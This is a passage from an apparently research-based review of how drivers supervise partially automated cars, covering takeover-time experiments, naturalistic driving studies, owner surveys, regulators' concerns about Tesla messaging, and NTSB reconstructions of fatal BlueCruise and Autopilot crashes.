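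Drivers given more warning spent part of the extra time deciding, so they reacted later but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Acceleration, including braking and sideways forces, indicates how rough the manoeuvre was, and it was two to three times as high for drivers coming out of automation as for manual drivers. Even with seven seconds' warning, drivers coming out of automation made rougher manoeuvres than manual drivers with five seconds, although they had more time left after reacting.

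Touching the wheel is a poor measure of regained control. In a 2014 report on the same two warning times, Gold and Bengler found that drivers' hands reached the wheel after about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. In the 2013 experiment, drivers began steering deliberately up to two seconds later, and only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the next lane empty. If there had been a car in the blind spot, some drivers who responded quickly might have steered into it. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

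A takeover request can draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite a 2024 experiment in which drivers directed 41 percent of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75 percent during manual driving. When the car issued a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose temporarily to 40 percent. In their own experiment, Cai and colleagues put 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator and gave them no other task. In automated mode, the drivers still spent long periods looking at the tablet that displayed the system's status. Level 3 allows drivers to look away, so this wasn't negligence, but it suggests that a screen meant to keep drivers informed can distract them from the traffic.

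Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average takeover times in such studies mostly fall between about two and six seconds. Drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, when they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request to take over was only visual or absent. Age had no consistent effect.

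These times are hard to interpret because they depend on urgency. A driver who takes six seconds may be unable to respond faster or may see no need to hurry. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. Experiments without time pressure therefore overstate how long drivers would take in an emergency.

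Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers. A car that allowed only the average time would give a large share of its drivers too little. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had more variation between drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang warn that individual times could have been much longer than the averages and that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured only the time of a takeover, not its quality.

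### What a few seconds cost at 70 mph

A car travelling at speed *v*, whose driver reacts after time *t* and then brakes with constant deceleration *a*, stops after a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres per second. Under hard braking of 7 m/s², it needs 70 metres to stop, however quickly the driver reacts. Each second of delay before braking adds another 31 metres.

The last column of this table assumes that the obstacle is 117 metres away when the driver could first notice the need to brake.

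| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching an obstacle 117 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 117 m | 0 (just stops) |
| 2.5 s | 78 m | 148 m | 47 mph |
| 3 s | 94 m | 164 m | 57 mph |
| 4 s | 125 m | 195 m | 70 mph |

A driver who takes one second longer to start braking hits the obstacle at 47 mph instead of narrowly missing it. A driver who needs four seconds hits it at full speed, because the car covers the 117 metres in 3.7 seconds. Steering around the obstacle can take less distance than stopping, but the next lane must be free, and checking it also takes time.

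In Lee and colleagues' experiment, set on a city street at 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres during a one-second delay. The delay may be different on a highway, but if it were the same, the car would travel more than twice as far and the collision would be far more severe.

### Drivers' sense of control and responsibility

A driver who does not feel in control of a Level 2 car may be slower to accept responsibility for what it does. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied this with 24 students and researchers in Delft. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and that responsibility for its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person.

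Participants wore a virtual reality headset and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept a fixed speed of 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. In every automated trial, the system failed to account for a motorcyclist and steered onto a collision course without warning.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force. Under traded control, the automation stops steering once the driver applies enough force, and takes over again after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. After each trial, participants rated statements, including ones about whether they had enough control and felt responsible for the driving.

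The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants commented that they felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or when there was a mismatch of intentions, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the sample was small and homogeneous and neither steering system was state of the art.

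A car that resists correction could plausibly make drivers slower to correct it next time, but the experiment did not show this. A driver may also feel fully in control and responsible, yet react too late.

### Which way the experiments are biased

Victor and colleagues' figure of 28 percent applies to one kind of obstacle, which became fully visible about three seconds before impact. It is not the general miss probability, the chance that a supervisor does not correct a dangerous failure in time. Many more drivers would probably have avoided the obstacle with ten seconds, and almost nobody could have with one second. No one knows how much time drivers have in typical failures on real roads, so 28 percent could be too high or too low as a general estimate.

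Frequent failures probably make drivers in experiments seem better at monitoring than owners, because people who expect a failure look for it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's 60 drivers faced 48 or 96 hazards an hour, Lee and colleagues staged an event about every minute, and George and colleagues' system failed in every automated trial, each of which lasted less than two minutes. One previous failure may not be enough to make drivers watch for the next. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five hit the bag.

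Because the danger isn't real, experiments can overstate how often drivers would fail to respond on the road. Some participants told Victor and colleagues that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and they might well have braked for a real car. Supervision offsets this to an unknown degree. Two test leaders rode in the Volvo, and Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton took away their participants' phones, both of which should make drivers more attentive than they would be alone.

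The choice of participants adds uncertainty. Volvo and BMW employees may trust their employers' technology more than the public does, which would make them worse supervisors, but they may also understand its limits better.

Most participants were new to the system they supervised, and it is not obvious which way this biases the results. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had 45 people make the same simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. The car allowed hands-free driving and had camera-based attention reminders modelled on the current UN rules. For 22 drivers, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the last trip, when it failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and drove on towards a construction barrier without warning. Drivers travelling at 30 km/h had almost six seconds from the sign to the barrier.

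Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who hit the barrier. The other 23 people, who had experienced five announced takeover requests on every trip, trusted the car less and reacted faster to the silent failure. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including one who crashed. The researchers tested the two groups several months apart and didn't assign people to them at random, so existing differences between the groups may account for some of the difference in results.

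If the finding holds, drivers who are new to the automation will monitor it better than owners of a car that almost never needs help, and worse than owners of a car that regularly does. Koopman's thousandth stop sign is an example of the first case. A two-hour simulator session in which the automation makes no mistakes gives only a hint of how drivers would behave after a year of such driving.

Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than its absolute crash rates, because much of the artificiality affects both conditions equally. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, drivers knew in both conditions that hazards were coming and that nobody could get hurt, but they still reacted later when supervising the car than when driving it.

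## Recordings and surveys of people who use the systems

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit a car with cameras and sensors and record people on their ordinary trips. According to the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), these recordings can last from several days to several years. The researchers don't stage failures or assign distracting tasks, so the recordings show what drivers choose to do. But dangerous failures are rare, so the recordings mostly measure attention and can't provide the probability that a driver will miss one.

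Some studies found much more distraction with partial automation on, and others found hardly any difference. Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as distraction, and part from which manual driving they used for comparison.

### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

Researchers from IIHS and MIT lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a hands-on partial automation system. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) report in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they became to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

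After a month, the ten drivers in this trial were about ten times as likely to take both hands off the wheel on Pilot Assist as at the beginning, according to *Rinse and repeat*, a reanalysis by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024). IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) put the increase at 17 times, but in the reanalysis that figure compares the odds on Pilot Assist with the odds in manual driving during the same two-week period. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their time on Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two.

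*Rinse and repeat* added 19 more drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. They coded highway video for "visual-manual" tasks, including using a phone, pressing buttons, eating and grooming. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these tasks.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
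|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The last column shows how little driving is behind the results for the first two groups, which seem to fit a pattern of drivers being careful with a new system and then relaxing. The ten drivers between the updates used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so 24.7 percent is about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. One or two drivers could have produced that figure.

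The nine drivers studied after both updates provide much more data. From the start, they were busy with other tasks for over 30 percent of their time on Pilot Assist. The coders recorded activities rather than glances, and counted holding a phone as an activity, so this figure doesn't measure how long the drivers looked away. Manipulating a phone, which includes texting, took up less than 1 percent of this group's time on Pilot Assist.

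It is also unclear why this group differed from the others. Its members had the new software, but they had also received training that emphasised the system's benefits, and the researchers had recruited them for their highway mileage. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead people to multitask sooner.

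For all visual-manual tasks combined, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons, those for the middle group in the last two weeks and the last group in the first two weeks. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that some people multitask more with partial automation, but poor evidence about how much more or how quickly the habit develops.

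The length of each distraction may matter more than the total. In the last group, an average episode lasted 19 seconds on Pilot Assist and 10 seconds in manual driving during the first two weeks. The gap then narrowed to 18 seconds on Pilot Assist and 13 seconds in manual driving.

### A larger trial that found little difference

For the NHTSA-funded *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars of five makes to 120 drivers near Washington, DC, for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of that distance with automated steering and speed control both active.

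Drivers were doing nothing besides driving in 40 percent of the 15-second video samples with both functions active, 38 percent with one active and 34 percent with neither. So they multitasked slightly less with partial automation, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance and did not change significantly over the four weeks.

This measure was very broad. The most common other activity was talking to a passenger, followed by monitoring or adjusting the instrument panel, which a driver has good reason to do while supervising automation. Counting these together with texting could hide an increase in dangerous ones.

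The gaze data are harder to dismiss, because if partial automation had made these drivers much less attentive, they should have looked away from the road much more. When drivers were doing something besides driving, their eyes were off the road for 13.2 percent of the time with both functions active and 11.7 percent with neither. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for traffic, weather and road type.

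Many of the drivers nevertheless used the systems in ways the manufacturers had not intended. In 19 percent of the samples with both functions active, drivers were on an unsuitable road, were driving in rain, or had both hands off the wheel. The researchers also examined 118 prompts for steering input issued while the driver's hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted to 95 of them, after 0.94 seconds on average. The researchers saw no reaction within five seconds to the other 23, although at least some of these drivers were watching the road and deliberately testing how long the car would continue.

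The trial recorded 13 crashes and near-crashes with both functions active, or 0.18 per 1,000 miles. With neither active, the rate at speeds above 40 mph was 0.16, based on seven events. There were too few events to show whether partial automation made driving safer or more dangerous.

### Where Tesla drivers look

In 2021, Morando and colleagues at MIT published a study of where Tesla owners looked around when they switched Autopilot off. They classed looks at the road, side windows and mirrors as related to driving, and looks down at a phone or lap as unrelated, according to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* on Cars.com. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports that drivers were noticeably less attentive with Autopilot on.

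CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* reports that about 22 percent of drivers looked away for more than two seconds with Autopilot on, and that fewer did without it, though the figure is probably a percentage of glances, not drivers. Morando and colleagues also saw far more hands-free driving than the Volvo researchers did, even though both systems were supposed to be used with hands on the wheel.

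The weakness of this comparison is that people often switch Autopilot off because something ahead needs their attention. They would look at the road more just afterwards even if Autopilot had not affected their attention.

### Functional vigilance

The best-known evidence in drivers' favour comes from the same MIT project. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions when control passed from Autopilot to the driver. They looked for "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash, and judged whether the driver had dealt with each in time.

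The researchers identified about 8,700 such situations. According to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of cases and responded promptly once it had developed in 4.5 percent. The researchers put the remaining 4.9 percent in an "other" category. They did not classify any responses as slow and found no missed hazards.

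Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* explains that the term covers both detecting critical signals and judging when and where to let the car drive. A driver who checks a message on an empty road and then takes over well before roadworks is functionally vigilant.

This seriously challenges the laboratory research. Mackworth's observers could not tell when the next double step was coming, whereas a driver can often see a difficult junction or a lane closure well in advance. If most of the automation's problems occur in places that look difficult, drivers need to know when to pay attention, rather than watch with constant intensity. Thousands of recordings suggest that these drivers usually did know.

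But Fridman and colleagues found no missed hazards partly because of how they chose their sample, which consisted of moments when control passed back to the driver. If Autopilot drifted towards a barrier and corrected itself while the driver was reading a text, the driver never took control, so the sample would not include the event. A driver who missed a hazard could enter the sample only by taking over late. To measure the share of failures that drivers miss, researchers would have to identify failures independently of what the driver did.

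Experience of Autopilot's shortcomings may also have helped keep these drivers alert, as Fridman and colleagues acknowledge. The study covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them on Autopilot, with roughly one tricky situation for every 13 miles of automated driving. That is much closer to Koopman's example of a car that misses half its stop signs than to his example of one that misses one in a thousand. This explanation also fits the Munich simulator experiment, in which people who had regularly needed to take over reacted faster to a silent failure.

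The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and the data contained no crashes. In The Drive, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer argues that enthusiasts, some of them probably Tesla shareholders, had a reason to drive well on camera. Niedermeyer discloses a history of friction with Fridman. This motive could explain some of the good behaviour, but keeping up an act for months would take remarkable discipline. A more worrying possibility is that vigilance declines over longer periods. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and blamed complacency.

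A newer dataset covers many more drivers and makes of car. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars ran openpilot, driving software that can either control the car or only record while the factory system controls it. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, which left 6,206.

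Drivers began to intervene before the automation switched off in 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is weak evidence of vigilance, since pressing the brake is a normal way to switch the automation off. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. This result is more informative because it suggests that drivers noticed when the car wasn't slowing as they would have.

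The danger often peaked after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

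Some of this delay is unavoidable because braking also takes time to build up in manual driving. The dataset also lacks gaze measurements and, like Fridman's, leaves out failures that drivers never noticed.

### Is distraction a cause or a choice?

Drivers would probably text more on quiet highways than in heavy traffic in any car. If they switch on the automation mainly on quiet highways and drive manually in heavy traffic, a study comparing automated with manual driving would make distraction due to the easy road look like an effect of the automation. Drivers may also switch on the automation because they already want to use their phones.

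Researchers can separate these explanations by sometimes taking away the driver's choice of whether to use automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) did this in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* with 30 commuters in Utah, who each drove one of five partially automated models for six to eight weeks. The researchers told the commuters not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They compared that day with another day that week with similar weather, when the commuters could use automation as they liked. The people who coded the video for distraction and fatigue did not know whether the automation was on.

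On days when they could choose, drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. They also texted more, did more non-driving tasks overall and showed more signs of fatigue with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. A conventional naturalistic study would have reported that automation makes drivers distracted and sleepy.

Most of these differences were not significant in the comparison with the days when automation was forbidden. Only listening to the radio, which is fairly harmless, was significantly more common with automation. Phone use increased over the weeks whether or not the drivers had automation available, so they may just have been getting used to the car or the cameras. This weakens the case for blaming automation whenever its users become more distracted over time. In the Volvo trial, two of the three groups also became more distracted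 when driving manually.

The comparison was flawed because drivers still chose where to use automation on permitted days. Comparing all driving on permitted days with all driving on forbidden days would have avoided this. However, the flaw should have made automation look worse, since the automated stretches were probably easier to drive than the average stretch on a forbidden day. This makes the lack of a clear increase in texting more convincing.

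It does not prove that automation has no effect. Average texting was somewhat higher with automation than on the forbidden days, and with 30 drivers a real increase could easily fail to reach significance. The commuters knew that cameras were recording them, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a recent at-fault accident. Cooper and colleagues also counted tasks and did not measure how long drivers looked away. Attention reminders became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel. (In another study, IIHS found that Tesla drivers learned to do this faster with practice.)

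The recordings were part of a wider project. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) described it for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US non-profit, in *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*. The project also measured brain activity and reactions to a simple detection task on test drives before and after the commuting weeks. According to Reagan and colleagues, workload was similar with and without automation on the first drives, but higher with automation after several weeks of practice. If so, the drivers had not simply disengaged mentally.

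Overall, the evidence suggests that much of the distraction seen with partial automation is a choice drivers make when the road looks easy. This is partly reassuring, because a driver who would eat at the wheel anyway should be safer in a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Reagan and colleagues accept this reasoning, all else being equal, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated the benefit.

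Choosing when to be distracted reduces risk only if drivers can predict where the automation will fail. They can see roadworks coming, but on an empty highway they may have no sign that the car will fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. Automation could also lengthen distractions without making them more frequent. A manual driver who looks down for too long starts to drift and has to look up, but lane centering prevents the drift and so removes that prompt. The longer episodes in the Volvo trial fit this explanation, although the drivers' choice of easy roads could also explain them.

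None of these trials could show whether the changes in behaviour cause crashes. The Volvo analysis covered about 8,600 miles, less than many Americans drive in a year. Studies of small groups of volunteers can show that a behaviour occurs, and sometimes what makes it more likely, but not how common it is among millions of owners. Volunteers who know that researchers will watch the video also probably behave better than average.

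### What owners believe

Surveys reach more people than in-car cameras do, and researchers can use them to ask about drivers' expectations. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, the share who said they felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving was 53 percent for Super Cruise, 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the automation on.

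In a survey of 600 people, about 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not reactivate, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022). Both systems had lockouts for inattention. If these respondents were remembering lockouts correctly, many users had ignored repeated reminders, not just a few reckless owners.

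Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) report in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* that many Super Cruise and Autopilot users believed they could do other tasks better while the system was on. Some users found the systems' reminders and lockouts annoying and tried to get around them, but most found them helpful and felt safer with them.

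It is less clear what "comfortable treating the car as self-driving" means in practice. A Super Cruise user might have meant taking both hands off the wheel, which the system allows. A driver can also feel comfortable and still watch the road, just as one who claims to be vigilant may not be. The answers are good evidence that many owners misunderstand their role, but they don't show that half of Super Cruise drivers have stopped supervising.

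The survey also cannot show that one system misleads people more than another, because their owners differ. According to Torque News, most Super Cruise owners surveyed were men over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and ProPILOT Assist owners included about as many women as men. People who want a car that drives itself may be more likely to buy a Tesla or a Cadillac with Super Cruise.

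### Product names and messages to drivers

The names manufacturers give their systems are one suspected source of these beliefs. "Autopilot" evokes an airliner, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver. The electric-car site InsideEVs reports that IIHS studied how people interpret such names and concluded that many imply more capability than the systems have. InsideEVs argues that the misunderstanding comes partly from inexperience, and that people learn a system's limits once they use it.

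The owner survey is evidence against relying on experience to correct the mistake, because its respondents used their systems regularly. It also casts some doubt on the idea that names are the main problem. Users of "Super Cruise" were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving, even though the name sounds like a better kind of cruise control. Being able to drive hands-free for an hour may do more than any name to convince drivers that the car drives itself.

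A carmaker's other messages can also contradict its owner's manual. According to Transport Topics, NHTSA told Tesla that seven of its posts, which showed disengaged drivers using Full Self-Driving, conflicted with the company's stated position that the driver must stay in control.

In 2025, NHTSA raised a more serious concern, about a function that suggested Full Self-Driving to drivers the car had identified as drowsy. Tanya Topka, director of the agency's defects investigation office, wrote to Tesla that the function could encourage overreliance and imply that the system was safe without continuous monitoring. She pointed out that it recommended automation when the driver might be unable to supervise it. She also cited two recent public statements by Tesla or its representatives, one of which promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention".

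A year later, in September 2026, Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois complained to the US transportation secretary about a message in Tesla cars that read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", Electrek reports. His letter also cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026).

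The videos show that drivers fall asleep while using these systems, but not how often, or whether the automation made them more likely to fall asleep. Cooper and colleagues point out that a driver filmed asleep might also have fallen asleep while driving manually and run off the road, in which case the automation may have prevented a crash.

The same argument is the best defence of Tesla's message. A drowsy driver who is determined to get home is probably safer if the car stays in its lane. But if the message persuades people to keep driving when they would otherwise have stopped to rest, the person supervising the car may be asleep when it fails. Which effect is larger depends on how many drivers would have stopped. Cooper and colleagues found no more signs of fatigue on days with automation than on days without it, but they filmed commuters in daylight, and the drivers who matter most here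 are tired people on long trips at night.

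## Investigations of individual crashes

Studies of volunteers rarely record a serious crash, but investigators can reconstruct one afterwards, and the data stored in a modern car can show them where the driver was looking and what the sensors had detected. In March 2026 the NTSB published a reconstruction of two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

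### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m., following navigation directions to a charging station. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators never found out why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone and killed the Honda's driver.

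The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control had approached the Honda moments earlier and changed lanes in time.

The Ford's driver monitoring system stored his gaze direction for the last five seconds. The distances below follow from the car's nearly constant speed.

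| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Console screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Console screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total. A driver at this speed who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard (7 m/s²) needs about 130 metres to stop. When he looked up at 120 metres, it was too late to stop, but braking could have cut the impact speed to about 26 mph, and he might have been able to steer around the Honda. When he next looked up, he had 1.6 seconds left, which is barely enough to react.

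The looks were probably also too short to show him that the Honda wasn't moving. From far away, a stopped car resembles a moving one until its image starts to grow noticeably. On a busy road, the surrounding traffic gives other clues, but this road was almost empty.

The car had reminded him to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each reminder meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, by adding these two glances to the final four seconds. The period is closer to 35 seconds, because the glance that triggered the earlier reminder must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact. The total also leaves out any shorter glances that did not trigger a reminder.

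When the later reminder came, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver apparently looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but he was looking at the console again three seconds later.

During those last five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Even a 0.2-second look at the road restarted its five-second timer, and he never looked at the console for longer than 1.6 seconds at a time. Each console glance was also within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car screens. The danger came from repeating such glances with almost no time on the road between them, which neither limit addresses. (Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, requires a two-second look at the road to reset the count.)

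### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95, through a work zone where the speed limit had been lowered from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had parked a Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph. Both of the other drivers died. One was standing beside the Elantra, and the other was getting out of it.

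The NTSB estimated from a later blood test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though perhaps too long before the crash for it to affect her driving. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

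Her speed greatly reduced the time she had to react. The curve and crest of the road limited the view of the Elantra to about 160 metres. To stop in time with hard braking, a driver would have to start braking within 2.8 seconds of it coming into view at 71 mph, or within about 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her could have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped cars shortly before the crash. Investigators could not tell whether it had, because the Ford's automation computer stored only two seconds of data from before the impact.

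The monitoring system recorded the driver's eyes on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with her thumb wrapped around it.

Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E at a Ford facility, with a man holding a phone where the object had been. The system classified him as looking through the windshield when he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways. It correctly classified his gaze as off the road when he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there. The camera was on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture anything held between the wheel and the windshield.

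The test shows that a driver could read a phone in this position without getting a reminder, but not that this driver was doing so. Investigators never obtained her phone. Network records for the hour before the crash show only six calls, none longer than five seconds and the last about nine minutes before impact. These records would not show whether she was using an app, so the NTSB describes phone use only as likely.

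The timing also makes it harder to tell how much the automation contributed to her inattention. She had switched BlueCruise on only 1 minute and 43 seconds before the crash, and the hands-free mode had been active for 86 seconds. The vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured over half-hour periods can hardly explain a lapse this soon. Ten seconds before she switched BlueCruise on, she was already driving at 77 mph with her eyes off the road. She may have been looking at the instrument panel to activate the system, or she may already have been distracted.

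### Driver, monitoring and vehicle

Both crashes required several things to go wrong at once.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Looked mostly at the navigation screen | Had drunk heavily, was speeding and was probably using a phone |
| Driver monitoring | Restarted its timer after looks of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds | Did not distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it |
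| Sensing and braking | Did not brake, and stored no record of what the sensors had detected | Did not brake, and registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Limits on speed | Allowed 75 mph, although cruise control ignored some stationary vehicles above 65 | Allowed 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |

Apart from the missing data in San Antonio, investigators found no malfunction in either car. The timers restarted as Ford had intended. Both cars were traveling faster than 65 mph. Above that speed, the cruise control did not respond to vehicles it had never detected moving, so it would not have slowed for the Honda even if it had detected it clearly.

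The Philadelphia car's records show that two seconds before impact, its sensors were tracking a moving car, probably the Genesis, that had shifted into the next lane. They registered the Elantra when it was 15 metres away, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late for anyone to act on it.

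Ford also offered cruise control that adjusts to the posted speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The feature was evidently off in the Philadelphia crash. Had it been on at its most permissive setting, the car would have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

The NTSB names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It lists the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as one in Philadelphia. It doesn't mention the monitoring system in either statement of cause, although it finds in the same report that Ford's design did not effectively reduce distraction. Which factor to call the cause is partly a judgement, because the two people in the road in Philadelphia might well have survived if the driver had been sober,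 had been driving at 45 mph, or had owned a car that brakes for stopped vehicles at highway speed.

The report also attributes both drivers' distraction to overreliance on the automation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were distracted. In any car, a man looking for a charging station might keep checking the map, and a drunk driver might pick up a phone. The San Antonio driver had bought his Mach-E new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, long enough to learn to trust it. But to show that trust explains his glances at the screen, investigators would need to know how often he looked at it when driving manually.

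### Four Autopilot crashes

The NTSB had already investigated four crashes of Teslas in which Autopilot was on.

| Crash | What happened | Impact speed | Who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | The car drove under a truck that was crossing the highway | 74 mph | Tesla driver |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | The vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the car hit a parked fire truck | 31 mph | Nobody |
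| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | The car steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | Tesla driver |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | The car drove under a truck that was crossing the highway | 69 mph | Tesla driver |

In every case, the driver failed to correct the car in time, which investigators attributed to inattention or distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The hazards were large objects, and in all but the Mountain View crash the automation kept the car in its lane and drove towards them. At Mountain View it steered the car into danger, which leaves a driver less time to react because the road ahead looks clear until the car leaves its lane.

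These Teslas monitored their drivers only through steering force. During the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. The Fords also had cameras, a large improvement, but in the last seconds before their crashes, both Ford drivers were inattentive and got no reminder.

The Delray Beach driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. As in the Philadelphia crash, that was too little time for monitoring to cause boredom or fatigue. If automation contributed to the drivers' inattention in these two crashes, it was probably because earlier trips had shaped what they expected of it, or because they switched it on to do something else.

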